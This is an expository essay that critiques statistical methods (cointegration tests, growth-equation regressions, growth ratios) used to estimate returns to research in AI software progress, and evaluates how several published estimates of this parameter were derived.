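An F-test checks whether $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both zero. It has two critical values, one for a stationary $x$ and one for an $x$ with a unit root. A statistic above both indicates a long-run relation whichever type $x$ is, and a statistic between them is inconclusive. The test is useful when unit-root tests can't classify the series, but the equation still uses four coefficients on nine observations. Adding one lag of each change leaves two degrees of freedom.

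Both tests come close to finding a relation in the ten-year example. Without lags, the Johansen trace statistic is 15.1, just below the 5% critical value of 15.41. The bounds test's F-statistic is 5.5, between the 5% bounds of 4.94 and 5.73.

Neither result deserves much weight, because those critical values are for long samples. *Numerical Distribution Functions of Likelihood Ratio Tests for Cointegration* (MacKinnon, Haug and Michelis, 1999) provides much more accurate values for the Johansen test, but they are also asymptotic, meaning that they apply to samples of unlimited length. Narayan's 2005 small-sample tables for the bounds test start at 30 observations. With only ten, either test could reject far more often than its nominal 5%, because it fits so many coefficients to so few data points. A researcher who tried all three tests and reported the most favourable one could easily present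 the ten-year example as borderline evidence of cointegration.

### Decades of national data

Economists have used these tests on national data to compare two theories of growth. In the semi-endogenous theory, which includes the Jones law with a positive $\beta$, productivity keeps growing only if research input keeps growing. In the Schumpeterian theory, $\beta$ is zero, but a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products, so growth depends on the *share* of resources that goes to research. If productivity growth is stationary, the semi-endogenous theory predicts that productivity is cointegrated with research input, and the Schumpeterian theory predicts that research input is cointegrated with the size of the economy.

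*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) tested both predictions on US data from 1950 to 2000. Productivity growth showed no trend, although the growth rate of the research workforce had fallen more than threefold. The Johansen trace statistic for productivity and research input was between 10.0 and 12.8, depending on the measure of input, so the test did not find cointegration. But the share of research in the economy appeared stationary on all seven measures.

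The software estimates a long-run relation even when the test doesn't find one. With US researchers as the input, the estimate implies an $r$ of 0.37. With research spending adjusted for productivity, it implies 0.64. With researchers in five large economies, the estimate has the wrong sign, which would make $r$ negative. Ha and Howitt attribute this to estimating a relation that doesn't exist. They acknowledge that failing to find cointegration doesn't refute the semi-endogenous theory, and that fifty years of data may be too few to detect it.

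Under the Jones law, fifty years of data may be too short to test for a long-run relation. US productivity grew by 1.4% a year on their measure. If $\beta$ were 1, a gap between productivity and its long-run level would take about fifty years to close by half. With efficiency growing at 0.8 a year, as in the ten-year example, the same $\beta$ would close half the gap in ten months. Ten years of AI data would therefore cover more of the adjustment than fifty years of US productivity data, though they still provide only ten observations.

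Other studies disagree with Ha and Howitt, and with one another. *An empirical note on R & D growth models with regional implications* (Saunoris and Payne, 2011) supports the Schumpeterian theory with US data from 1960 to 2007. *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation* (Bottazzi and Peri, 2005) pooled data from 15 rich countries from 1973 to 1999, measuring knowledge by patents and input by research employment. It found that a country's research employment, its own stock of knowledge and the international stock move together in the long run, which supports the semi-endogenous theory. A rise in US research had its largest effect on innovation after five to ten years, a delay that would span most of the AI record.

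*Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Herzer, 2020) reviews 17 studies that test the two theories against each other. Nine favour the Schumpeterian theory, one favours the pure semi-endogenous theory, and three support a hybrid. Another three contradict every version, and one is evidence against the semi-endogenous theory without supporting its rival. Madsen's 2008 study of international data, one of the nine, found strong evidence that research input is cointegrated with the size of the economy and relatively weak evidence that it is cointegrated with productivity.

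Herzer thinks many of these results are unreliable. Some studies, including Ha and Howitt's, filled long gaps in their researcher counts by interpolation, which can hide cointegration. Patents are also a questionable measure of knowledge. The growth of the US patent stock from 1980 to 2014 would imply that output per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but it grew by only 1.6%. The problem with patents affects Bottazzi and Peri's study and a 2006 study by Abdih and Joutz. The latter found that research input raises patenting, but it did not test the Schumpeterian alternative.

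The number of lags can also reverse a test's result. The share of researchers in US employment roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, so it can hardly be stationary. Yet Herzer's Dickey-Fuller test classified the share as stationary with one lag, the number that standard criteria select, but not with four.

Herzer uses researcher counts without interpolation and finds that productivity *is* cointegrated with research input in the US and in a panel of 19 other countries. The share of researchers has a unit root, contrary to the Schumpeterian theory.

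| Study | Data | Years | Is knowledge cointegrated with research input? | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Howitt | US productivity | 51 | Not found | 0.37 with US researchers |
| Bottazzi and Peri | Patents, 15 countries | 27 | Yes | – |
| Herzer | US productivity | 34 | Yes | 0.38 |
| Herzer | Productivity, 19 countries | 20–34 | Yes | 0.17 |

The two US estimates differ more than they appear to, because they measure productivity differently. Ha and Howitt measure it as the equivalent increase in labour, which grows about 1.5 times as fast as Herzer's measure. In Herzer's units, their estimate would be about 0.25. All of these values are below 1, but they describe whole economies and provide little evidence about $r$ for AI software.

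When Herzer used inflation-adjusted research spending instead of researcher counts, the results supported neither theory. The estimated speed of adjustment is also implausible. About 34% of each gap closes in a year. Herzer replaces the logarithm of the growth rate with the growth rate itself, and so reads this figure as $\beta$. Under the Jones law, the figure is $\beta$ times the growth rate. Since US productivity grows at about 1% a year, $\beta$ would have to be about 34, and doubling productivity would cut its growth by a factor of 17 billion. The mistake cancels out of $r$, because it rescales $\lambda$ and $\beta$ equally. But something other than the Jones law, perhaps the business cycle, probably explains most of the adjustment in Herzer's data.

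With 34 to 51 yearly values, careful researchers reach opposite conclusions about the same country, depending on how they measure research and choose lags. Researchers studying AI have to make the same choices with a fifth to a third as much data.

### Cointegration among AI and robotics patents

Patent data on AI cover a longer period. Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, sorted patents into core AI, traditional robots and robots with AI functions. They built yearly series from 1980 to 2018, with 39 values each, and applied the Engle-Granger procedure to each pair of series in China, the US, Europe, Japan and South Korea.

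In China, core AI is cointegrated with AI-enhanced robots, with a test statistic of −5.07 when patents are grouped by filing office and −4.71 when grouped by the applicant's country. In the US, the two types of robot are the only cointegrated pair by filing office, and no pair is cointegrated by applicant. Europe and Japan also show some cointegration by filing office and none by applicant. Guidetti and colleagues interpret the contrast between China and the US as a sign that the Chinese state coordinates research more closely.

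The reported significance levels appear too generous. A statistic of −3.11 for two types of robot worldwide is reported as significant at the 5% level, which is consistent with the ordinary Dickey-Fuller threshold of about −2.94. But the Engle-Granger threshold for two series of this length is about −3.50 by MacKinnon's formula. At that threshold, the worldwide result and the one US result by filing office (−3.37) are no longer significant, but the main Chinese results still are.

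The study also reports more than 130 such tests across countries and technical fields, so about seven would be significant at the 5% level by chance even with correct thresholds. Most of the series also accelerate after 2010, and two kinds of patenting that surge in the same country at about the same time can appear cointegrated because of that one episode.

The larger limitation for estimating $r$ is that both series in every pair count patents. Cointegration between them could show that two kinds of invention rise together, but not how either responds to research effort. A comparable test of the Jones law for AI would need about forty years of data on research input and algorithmic efficiency, but the efficiency series go back only about a decade.

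## Estimate the growth equation directly

Erdil and colleagues turn the logarithmic form of the Jones law into an ordinary regression. For yearly data it is

$$\ln(\Delta y_k) = \ln\theta - \beta\, y_{k-1} + \lambda\, x_k + e_k$$

The left side of the growth equation is the logarithm of efficiency's growth over the year, and the right side contains efficiency at the start of the year and research input during that year. The regression estimates $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, so a researcher can test whether $\lambda$ is zero instead of assuming that it isn't.

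The equation works only if efficiency rises in every period, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. This excludes series of record results that have flat years, as they often do. A series read off a fitted exponential curve has the same growth rate every year, so the regression returns $\lambda = \beta = 0$ with a perfect fit. The equation is also an approximation that works best over short periods, though Erdil and colleagues find that most of the error affects $\theta$, the least important parameter.

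The ten-year example has no flat years:

| Change to year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln(\Delta y_k)$ | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| $y_{k-1}$ | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| $x_k$ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

Least squares gives $\beta = 0.63$ with a standard error of 0.28, and $\lambda = 1.20$ with a standard error of 0.54. Both t-statistics are 2.2, just short of the 2.45 needed for significance at the 5% level with six degrees of freedom. A one-sided test for a positive $\lambda$, as the theory suggests, requires only 1.94 and would find the effect significant, even though the deviations of the two series from their trends are uncorrelated by construction. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is 1.92, again close to the growth-ratio estimate.

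### Two regressors that rise together

By Frisch and Waugh's result, the regression estimates $\lambda$ only from the part of $x$ that $y_{k-1}$ does not account for. Let $\rho$ now stand for the correlation between these two regressors. The leftover part of $x$ has a sum of squares of $S_{xx}(1-\rho^2)$, so if the errors have variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\lambda) = \frac{\sigma^2}{S_{xx}(1-\rho^2)}$$

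The formula for $\hat\beta$ is the same, with the sum of squares of $y_{k-1}$ in place of $S_{xx}$. For regressors with a given spread, $S_{xx}$ is proportional to the number of observations $n$. So $n$ observations whose regressors have correlation $\rho$ give estimates of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ only as precise as those from $n(1-\rho^2)$ observations with uncorrelated regressors.

In the ten-year example, $\rho$ is 0.989 and $1-\rho^2$ is 0.021. The nine observations are worth about a fifth of one.

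The *ratio* of the two exponents is much less affected, because the errors in the two estimates offset each other. If the regression overestimates $\lambda$ by 0.5, it usually overestimates $\beta$ by about 0.25. The combination $\lambda - 2\beta$ has a standard error of only 0.08, compared with 0.54 for $\lambda$ alone. The usual approximation for a ratio gives $r$ a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.2.

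That interval is unreliable here because it assumes that $\beta$ differs from zero, which a t-statistic of 2.2 doesn't establish. An exact calculation that allows for the chance that $\beta$ is zero excludes no value of $r$. This makes sense, since there is no ratio to estimate if both exponents are zero.

Forecasters who need both exponents usually have to assume one. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an $r$ of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' software estimates, assumes that $\lambda$ is 0.4, and calculates a $\beta$ of 0.32, with about an order of magnitude of uncertainty. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.8 would give the same $r$ and fit a decade of steady growth equally well. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, a tenfold rise in efficiency increases its growth rate by 20% with the first pair and by 58% with the second.

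### Sixty-seven years of US productivity

Erdil and colleagues met this problem in data well known to economists, from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper presents evidence from many industries that research effort rises while research productivity falls. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper also compiles yearly figures for the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by a researcher's wage, for which it uses the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

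Over this period productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the growth-ratio estimate is 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' method, which sets $\lambda$ to 1, gives $\beta = 3.1$, or an $r$ of 0.32.

The correlation between the two series is 0.974, so $1-\rho^2$ is 0.051. For separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$, the 67 yearly values are therefore only about as informative as 3 values would be if the series were uncorrelated. Erdil and colleagues call trying to separate the two hopeless.

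They made it anyway, to show what happens. They couldn't use the regression because productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so they fitted a version of the law with random shocks by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The 67 values give 66 pairs of consecutive years. They estimated $\beta$ at 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and $\lambda$ at 1.33 (standard error 0.82). They got the standard errors by refitting the model to 100 bootstrap samples, which are artificial variants of the data.

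The ratio of the two estimates is 0.245, but its standard error is 17.4. Erdil and colleagues point out that the standard error should be infinite, since some samples put an exponent near or below zero. In 6 of the 100 samples, $\lambda$ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Dropping those six gives the earlier, precise-looking result, an $r$ of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056.

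So the small standard error depends entirely on assuming that research input affects productivity. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without that effect, gives only weak evidence for it (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove US productivity needs independent reasons for believing it. They think this strengthens earlier criticism of Bloom and colleagues' choice of input measure.

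This is a fair conclusion about the data, but it is not evidence that researchers have no effect. The estimate is less than half a standard error from 1, the value of $\lambda$ that Bloom and colleagues assume.

### Drift that looks like diminishing returns

The growth equation has a second problem, which better-behaved inputs would only partly fix. One of its regressors, $y_{k-1}$, is the lagged value of the series whose growth the equation explains. If that series is a random walk with drift, the true $\beta$ is zero, but the estimate will usually be positive in a short sample.

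This happens because a random walk seems to keep returning to any line fitted through it, which is also why the Dickey-Fuller test has unusual thresholds. In the growth equation, this apparent return looks like evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

A wrongly positive estimate of $\beta$ also pushes up the estimate of $\lambda$, the coefficient on research input $x$. The term $-\beta y_{k-1}$ falls steadily as efficiency rises, but actual growth hasn't fallen, so another term has to offset it. The only other rising variable in the equation is $x$, and its term offsets the fall completely when $\lambda$ equals $\beta$ times $g_A/g_I$. Two unrelated series therefore tend to produce a positive $\beta$, a positive $\lambda$, and a ratio $\lambda/\beta$ close to the growth-ratio estimate, as in the ten-year example.

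Any other rising variable would work as well. Replacing $x$ with the year number in the example gives a $\beta$ of 0.86 and a coefficient on the year of 0.68. Dividing the year coefficient by $\beta$ gives 0.78, roughly the yearly growth of efficiency.

It may seem that a steep drift should protect against the bias, and without $x$ it would. Kiviet and Phillips (2003), in *Moment approximation for least squares estimators in dynamic regression models*, studied a regression of a random walk with drift on a constant and its own previous value. The bias in the coefficient is approximately

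$$-\frac{6}{T^2}\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the shocks}}{\text{drift}}\right)^2$$

For $y$ in the ten-year example, that is only −0.004. In their simulations with 20 observations, the bias was −0.015 when the drift was as large as a typical shock and −0.22 when the drift was a tenth of that size. A strong drift reduces the bias because it spreads the lagged level over a wide range, so the shocks are small by comparison.

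Adding $x$ removes this protection because $x$ accounts for nearly all of the steady rise in $y_{k-1}$, which leaves the regression with the wandering part, where the bias is. Kiviet and Phillips had to exclude the extreme case, in which the extra regressor is a straight line with no real effect, because their approximations break down in that case.

Van Giersbergen (2004) showed that, in stable series, an intercept and a trend together add twice as much bias as an intercept alone. This agrees with the $(2+4\rho)/T$ formula used earlier on US output, where $\rho$ is the persistence of shocks. Extending the formula to a unit root ($\rho = 1$) gives a bias of about $-6/T$.

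### How large the bias could be

None of these studies estimates the bias in $\beta$ for AI or for US productivity, but a rough calculation is possible. When growth stays near its average $\bar g$, its logarithm is approximately $\ln\bar g + (\Delta y - \bar g)/\bar g$. A coefficient in a regression of growth itself is therefore $\bar g$ times the corresponding coefficient in the growth equation, and the bias has to be divided by $\bar g$:

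$$\text{bias in } \hat\beta \approx \frac{6}{T\,\bar g}$$

This treats research input as an exact straight line. Real input departs from its line, and these departures dilute the bias. Kiviet and Phillips have a more general formula for such cases, in which the bias is about half of $T$ minus the number of other regressors, times the variance of the estimate. The constant counts as a regressor, so there are two. Putting the estimated standard error into their formula and again dividing by average growth gives

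$$\text{bias in } \hat\beta \approx \frac{(T-2)\,\bar g}{2}\times(\text{standard error of }\hat\beta)^2$$

One of their simulations had 20 observations and a trending regressor with a real effect. The general formula predicted a bias of −0.205 in the coefficient, and the actual bias was −0.178. Both versions appear below.

| Series | $T$ | Average growth | Bias if input is a straight line | Bias from the standard error | Estimated $\beta$ |
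|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year example | 9 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| US productivity | 66 | 0.0141 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 5.42 |

A US productivity series that only drifts, with no diminishing returns, could easily produce an estimate of 5.42. Even the smaller correction would reduce $\beta$ to 2.6 and $\lambda$ to about 0.55, leaving both within about one standard error of zero. The bias is so large because of the division by growth. The US series has seven times as many observations as the ten-year example, but productivity grows sixty times more slowly.

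The calculation is accurate only to an order of magnitude. It assumes that shocks are independent from year to year and that efficiency doesn't influence research input. It also applies linear regression formulas to a US estimate that came from maximum likelihood. The straight-line version probably understates the bias for a true random walk, because its formula is least accurate in that case.

The US p-value of 0.13 has the same weakness. It relies on a standard large-sample distribution, which isn't valid when productivity has a unit root and input is close to a straight line. The correct p-value is probably higher.

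Bloom and colleagues' own estimate doesn't have this problem because it doesn't require a regression on the lagged level. They assume that $\lambda$ is 1 and observe that growth hasn't risen along with the number of researchers, so $\beta$ has to be positive. The conclusion depends on the assumption about $\lambda$ and on the measure of research input.

Measurement error pushes $\beta$ in the same direction, because overstating one year's efficiency understates growth over the following year, which looks like diminishing returns. In the ten-year example, independent errors of about 20% in each year's efficiency would be enough to produce a $\beta$ of roughly 0.55. Real estimates of algorithmic efficiency probably have larger errors.

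### Chess, where input varies

Erdil and colleagues had much better data for the chess engine Stockfish, with 255 efficiency values. They measured efficiency from its Elo rating, a score based on results against other versions, treating a gain of about 100 points as equivalent to a doubling of compute. For research input, they counted the tests completed each day on Fishtest, a public platform that tests proposed changes on volunteers' computers, and averaged the count over 30 days.

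The number of tests rises and falls, and its correlation with efficiency is much weaker than the one in the US data, so the estimates are more precise.

| | US productivity | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ (standard error) | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
| $\lambda$ (standard error) | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| $r$ (standard error) | 0.251 (0.056), assuming $\lambda > 0$ | 0.825 (0.15) |
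| Growth-ratio estimate | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| p-value for no effect of input | 0.13 | 0.004 |

Variation in the input helps more than having 255 values. As with unit-root tests, sampling more often doesn't make the data cover more than ten years. But each burst of testing accompanied by faster progress helps to estimate the growth equation, and ten years can include many bursts. The lagged-level bias is also small here, about 0.01 by the same rough formula, because the standard error of $\beta$ is so low.

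Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the growth-ratio estimate is 2.4, nearly three times the fitted $r$, which is below 1. Under the balanced-path error formula, both values can be right only if the growth rate of efficiency fell by around 16% a year on average. Erdil and colleagues show that dividing growth rates works well when input rises steadily and $\lambda$ is large, but can mislead when $\lambda$ is small, as it is here. Stockfish's switch to a small neural network in 2020, which produced a sudden jump in efficiency, may also contribute to the gap, because the jump counts fully in the average growth rate, while the fitted model can treat it as a rare random shock.

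This should worry anyone who relies on growth ratios for AI. In the US data, the ratio and the fitted value agree, but the fit had little information beyond the two trends. They disagree badly in the chess data, where input varied enough for a real comparison.

Erdil and colleagues also checked the chess result by cross-validation. They fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, once with $\lambda$ free and once with $\lambda$ set to zero, so that input had no effect, and tested each version on the remaining 20%. The version with $\lambda$ free did better by 2.79 units of log-likelihood, which means it made the unseen data about 16 times as probable. They call this advantage slight. It also comes from a single split, chosen so that the 2020 jump fell in the first part. With an earlier split, neither version would have been fitted to data containing the jump, and the comparison would have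 depended on which one happened to allow slightly larger shocks.

A harder problem is that people may test more when progress looks easy, which would exaggerate the effect of testing. The bias could also go the other way if people work harder when progress stalls. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing research input. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found none that was convincing and had enough data.

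They consider this a serious problem only for chess, because the US estimate wasn't significant in the first place. That reasoning seems hasty. If governments and firms spend more on research when productivity disappoints, their response would hide a real effect, and we would expect an insignificant estimate.

### What the random shocks assume

The models behind both sets of estimates treat luck as part of the research process. In the simplest version, each unit of research effort makes an independent random contribution to $A^\beta$:

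$$A(t_2)^\beta - A(t_1)^\beta = \beta\left[X\!\left(\int_0^{t_2} I^\lambda dt\right) - X\!\left(\int_0^{t_1} I^\lambda dt\right)\right]$$

Here $X$ is a process that drifts upward in random steps, and research input sets how fast the process runs. Doubling $I^\lambda$ in a year doubles the number of steps in that year. Erdil and colleagues fitted versions that keep this idea but let the size of the random steps also depend on the level of efficiency. The steps follow a normal distribution for US productivity, while for Stockfish they can include large upward jumps.

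Estimating the growth equation directly deals with one kind of serial correlation. In the model, a lucky discovery raises every later value of $A$, so efficiency can drift away from any fixed line. A levels regression counts each year of that drift as new evidence, whereas the growth equation compares each value only with the one before it.

But the fitting procedure multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, which is correct only if the steps themselves are independent. Farmer and Lafond's pooled forecasts of 53 technologies suggested a serial correlation of about 0.45 in yearly changes. If the chess shocks had the same correlation between neighbouring observations, and testing changed slowly, the standard error of $\lambda$ should be about 40% larger, and the p-value would rise from 0.004 to roughly 0.04. Nobody knows whether the chess shocks are this correlated, since the 0.45 comes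 from yearly data on other technologies, and errors in measuring Elo would lower the correlation.

The form of the shocks also matters. They could affect each unit of research separately or all research at once, as when a new technique makes a whole year's work more productive. The two versions look almost identical when written as equations, but Erdil and colleagues found that the choice between them substantially changes the estimates of $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $r$. They recommend using the data to choose. That is reasonable with 255 observations, but nine yearly growth rates for AI would be too few to choose between the versions or to check for independence.

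For domains where only an average rate of progress is available, such as computer vision, Erdil and colleagues combined the same kind of model with prior assumptions about its parameters, so they could get an estimate from a single observation.

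## Judge the published estimates for AI

A reader judging a published estimate of $r$ for AI can check how many years it covers and how many independent observations those years contain. The reader can also check whether the analysis used levels, changes, or only a ratio of growth rates, whether it separated research input from everything else that rose over the same period, and whether it tested the errors for serial correlation. The last check is whether any result would have counted against research input having an effect, and for most of the estimates below, none would have.

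### One growth rate per field

The most widely reused figures come from Erdil and colleagues, who estimated $r$ for four software fields besides chess. For each field, they had a count of authors over time but only one average rate of efficiency growth.

| Field | Years | Efficiency doubles every | Growth ratio | Estimated $r$ (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
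| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

The highest $r$ in the table is for SAT solvers, and it depends on a rate that was barely measured. Erdil and colleagues derived that rate from one sentence in a paper's abstract, which said that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

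Erdil and colleagues estimated an interval for $r$ from a single observed growth rate. They started from very broad priors for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which on their own would put $r$ anywhere from 0.03 to 37.5, and were somewhat surprised by how much the observation narrowed that range. But the model also needs a prior for the initial growth rate of efficiency, which they scaled to $r$ times the growth rate of research input, its value on a balanced growth path. An observed growth ratio of 1.45 therefore pulls the estimate of $r$ towards 1.45. In all four fields, the estimate lies between the growth ratio and 1, the prior median of $r$.

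The priors also allow only positive values of $\lambda$, so this method can't find that research has no effect. Any series with the same yearly growth as the author count would have given the same answer. Erdil and colleagues say that an input measure should pass the basic test of rejecting $\lambda = 0$ before anyone relies on it for predictions, and that input measures often fail. Their chess data passed, but they didn't apply the test to the four other fields. They also warn that with so little data nobody can check whether the model fits.

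The computer vision estimate matters most because other estimates build on it. Its growth ratio implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If a narrower definition of the field had raised that growth to 2.5-fold, the ratio would have been 1.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 by judgement

Two 2025 papers from the research organisation Forethought use these figures to ask whether progress would accelerate once AI systems do all the research. The earlier one, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, lists the results of Erdil and colleagues and adds an estimate of $r$ for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, so $r$ would be about 4.

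Close to half of the classes barely improved, so the median lies just above them, and a slightly different sample could have put $r$ near zero. Also, if the same growth in the number of programmers accompanied no progress in one class and rapid progress in another, the total number of programmers is a poor measure of the effort behind either.

Eth and Davidson then allow for gains that training efficiency misses, such as new capabilities, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. They halve this to 0.5 to 2 because their scenario holds hardware constant, and they acknowledge that growing hardware may have made past software progress possible. Halving may be sensible, but they did not estimate the size of this adjustment. In the ten-year example, halving $r$ from 2 to 1 would mean attributing half of efficiency growth to something other than research input.

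The sequel, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes each adjustment explicit:

| Step | Multiply by | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision estimate | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
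| No new scales of hardware to develop algorithms for | 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 in the first adjustment is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would make the final answer 1.0, and using 2.5 would make it 1.5.

The factor of 9/16 comes from a second measurement of efficiency in computer vision, in which OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9. Davidson and Houlden prefer OpenAI's measurement for this step because it holds performance fixed. But if that measurement is better, and the number of authors grew at the same rate over its slightly shorter period, the original growth ratio was only about 0.8.

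Davidson and Houlden set bounds a factor of 3 either side of the median, so $r$ lies between 0.4 and 3.6, and they spread the probability evenly on a log scale. The probability that $r$ exceeds 1 is then $\ln 3.6/\ln 9$, or 58%, which is the source of their statement that progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate after the initial speed-up. The only input to this probability that comes from the data is the 1.4, and the others are judgement.

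A factor of 3 is a reasonable allowance for errors in the adjustments. If each of the five adjustments had a 90% range of a factor of 1.5 either way, and their errors were independent, combining them with the interval for computer vision would give a factor of about 2.9. However, the range doesn't account for the possibility that author counts have little to do with efficiency. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their inputs are weak, call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

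### ln 3 divided by ln 3

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues from September 2026 is simpler. They take efficiency to triple each year, and they assume that research staff and experimental compute triple too, so

$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

The unknown spending shares don't matter because both inputs grow at the same rate. The published estimates leave out the compute that runs AI research assistants, on the grounds that its share of spending is probably still low.

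The tripling of efficiency is an average for 2012 to 2023, while the staff counts cover roughly 2022 to 2025. The calculation therefore also assumes that neither growth rate changed much between the two periods. Cunningham and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to the steady record of algorithmic progress. That record is weak support, since the 2024 estimate they use was derived by assuming exponential growth.

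They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. Dividing each by the same $\ln 3$ gives very different values of $r$:

| Efficiency growth per year | $r$ |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (small training runs) | 0.37 |
| 2.5× (frontier training runs) | 0.83 |
| 3× (their choice) | 1 |
| 3.5× (including gains after training) | 1.14 |
| 10× (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 2.10 |

The choice affects their main conclusion. In their model, with $r = 1$, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%, so they conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining. The threshold is inversely proportional to $r$, and 9% would be enough if efficiency grew about sevenfold a year or more. Ho's best guess would therefore reverse the conclusion. However, the 9% is probably too high, because it relies on engineers'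 reports that AI makes them four times as productive.

The $r$ of 1 from Cunningham and colleagues can't be compared directly with the 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden. The first is the return to researchers' labour and compute for experiments together, while the second is the return to labour alone, with compute held constant. Davidson and Houlden give labour half the weight in research input, so in their model the return to labour and compute together is 2.4. With the same weights, Cunningham and colleagues' figure would imply a return to labour alone of 0.5. The two papers also define software progress differently, since Davidson and Houlden count gains in capability as well as efficiency.

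### A ratio can't fail a test

None of this is spurious regression in the strict sense. A growth ratio can't be falsely significant, but only because it involves no significance test and has no t-statistic or R-squared.

Swapping the author counts for computer vision and reinforcement learning produces estimates that look as reasonable as the correct ones. Dividing efficiency growth in computer vision by the growth in reinforcement-learning authors gives 2.0, and the opposite mismatch gives 1.2. The correct pairings give 1.45 and 1.66. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake, but a method that relied on a real link between research and progress should do worse with the wrong researchers.

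Agreement between published estimates adds little evidence for a similar reason. Both Forethought papers depend on the computer-vision ratio. *GATE*, the economic model of automation, also takes its $r$ from the software estimates of Erdil and colleagues. Treating these as separate confirmations would count the same two trends several times.

### When compute and the calendar rise together

Some studies do use regressions. The most instructive relate AI capabilities to compute and provide the numerator of $r$, the growth of efficiency.

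In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then modelled a system's capability $C$ as

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is its training compute and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms. The growth rate of efficiency is the yearly rise in $b$ divided by $k$. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year while training compute grew about fivefold, or 1.6 in logarithms, so roughly

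$$0.55 = 1.6\,k + \text{yearly rise in } b$$

As in the ten-year example, there is one equation and two unknowns. The frontier trend can't rule out that $k$ is 0.34, and if it were, compute would explain all the progress and algorithms would not have improved.

Ho, Denain and colleagues get around this by estimating $k$ from models that differ in size but share the same data and algorithms. They had three such families from Meta, with four models in each:

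| How they estimated $k$ | $k$ | Efficiency growth per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA family | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 family | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8) |

The pooled regression uses far more models and has a much narrower interval, but Ho, Denain and colleagues warn that it is biased. Later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so the regression gives compute credit for some of the algorithmic progress. The estimate of $k$ is then too high, and the estimate of efficiency growth is too low. (The pooled figure follows the models with the best algorithms and the other three follow the most capable models. For the most capable models, pooling gives 2.7×.)

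Comparing models within a family is the better design because compute varies while the algorithms stay fixed. Its weakness is that each $k$ comes from only four models, yet the intervals for the three families treat $k$ as known and reflect only the scatter in the trend of $b$. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. If research input triples each year, moving from 3.5× to 20× raises $r$ from 1.1 to 2.7.

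*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases a causal forecast on two trends. METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. The paper derives that if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon will halve too.

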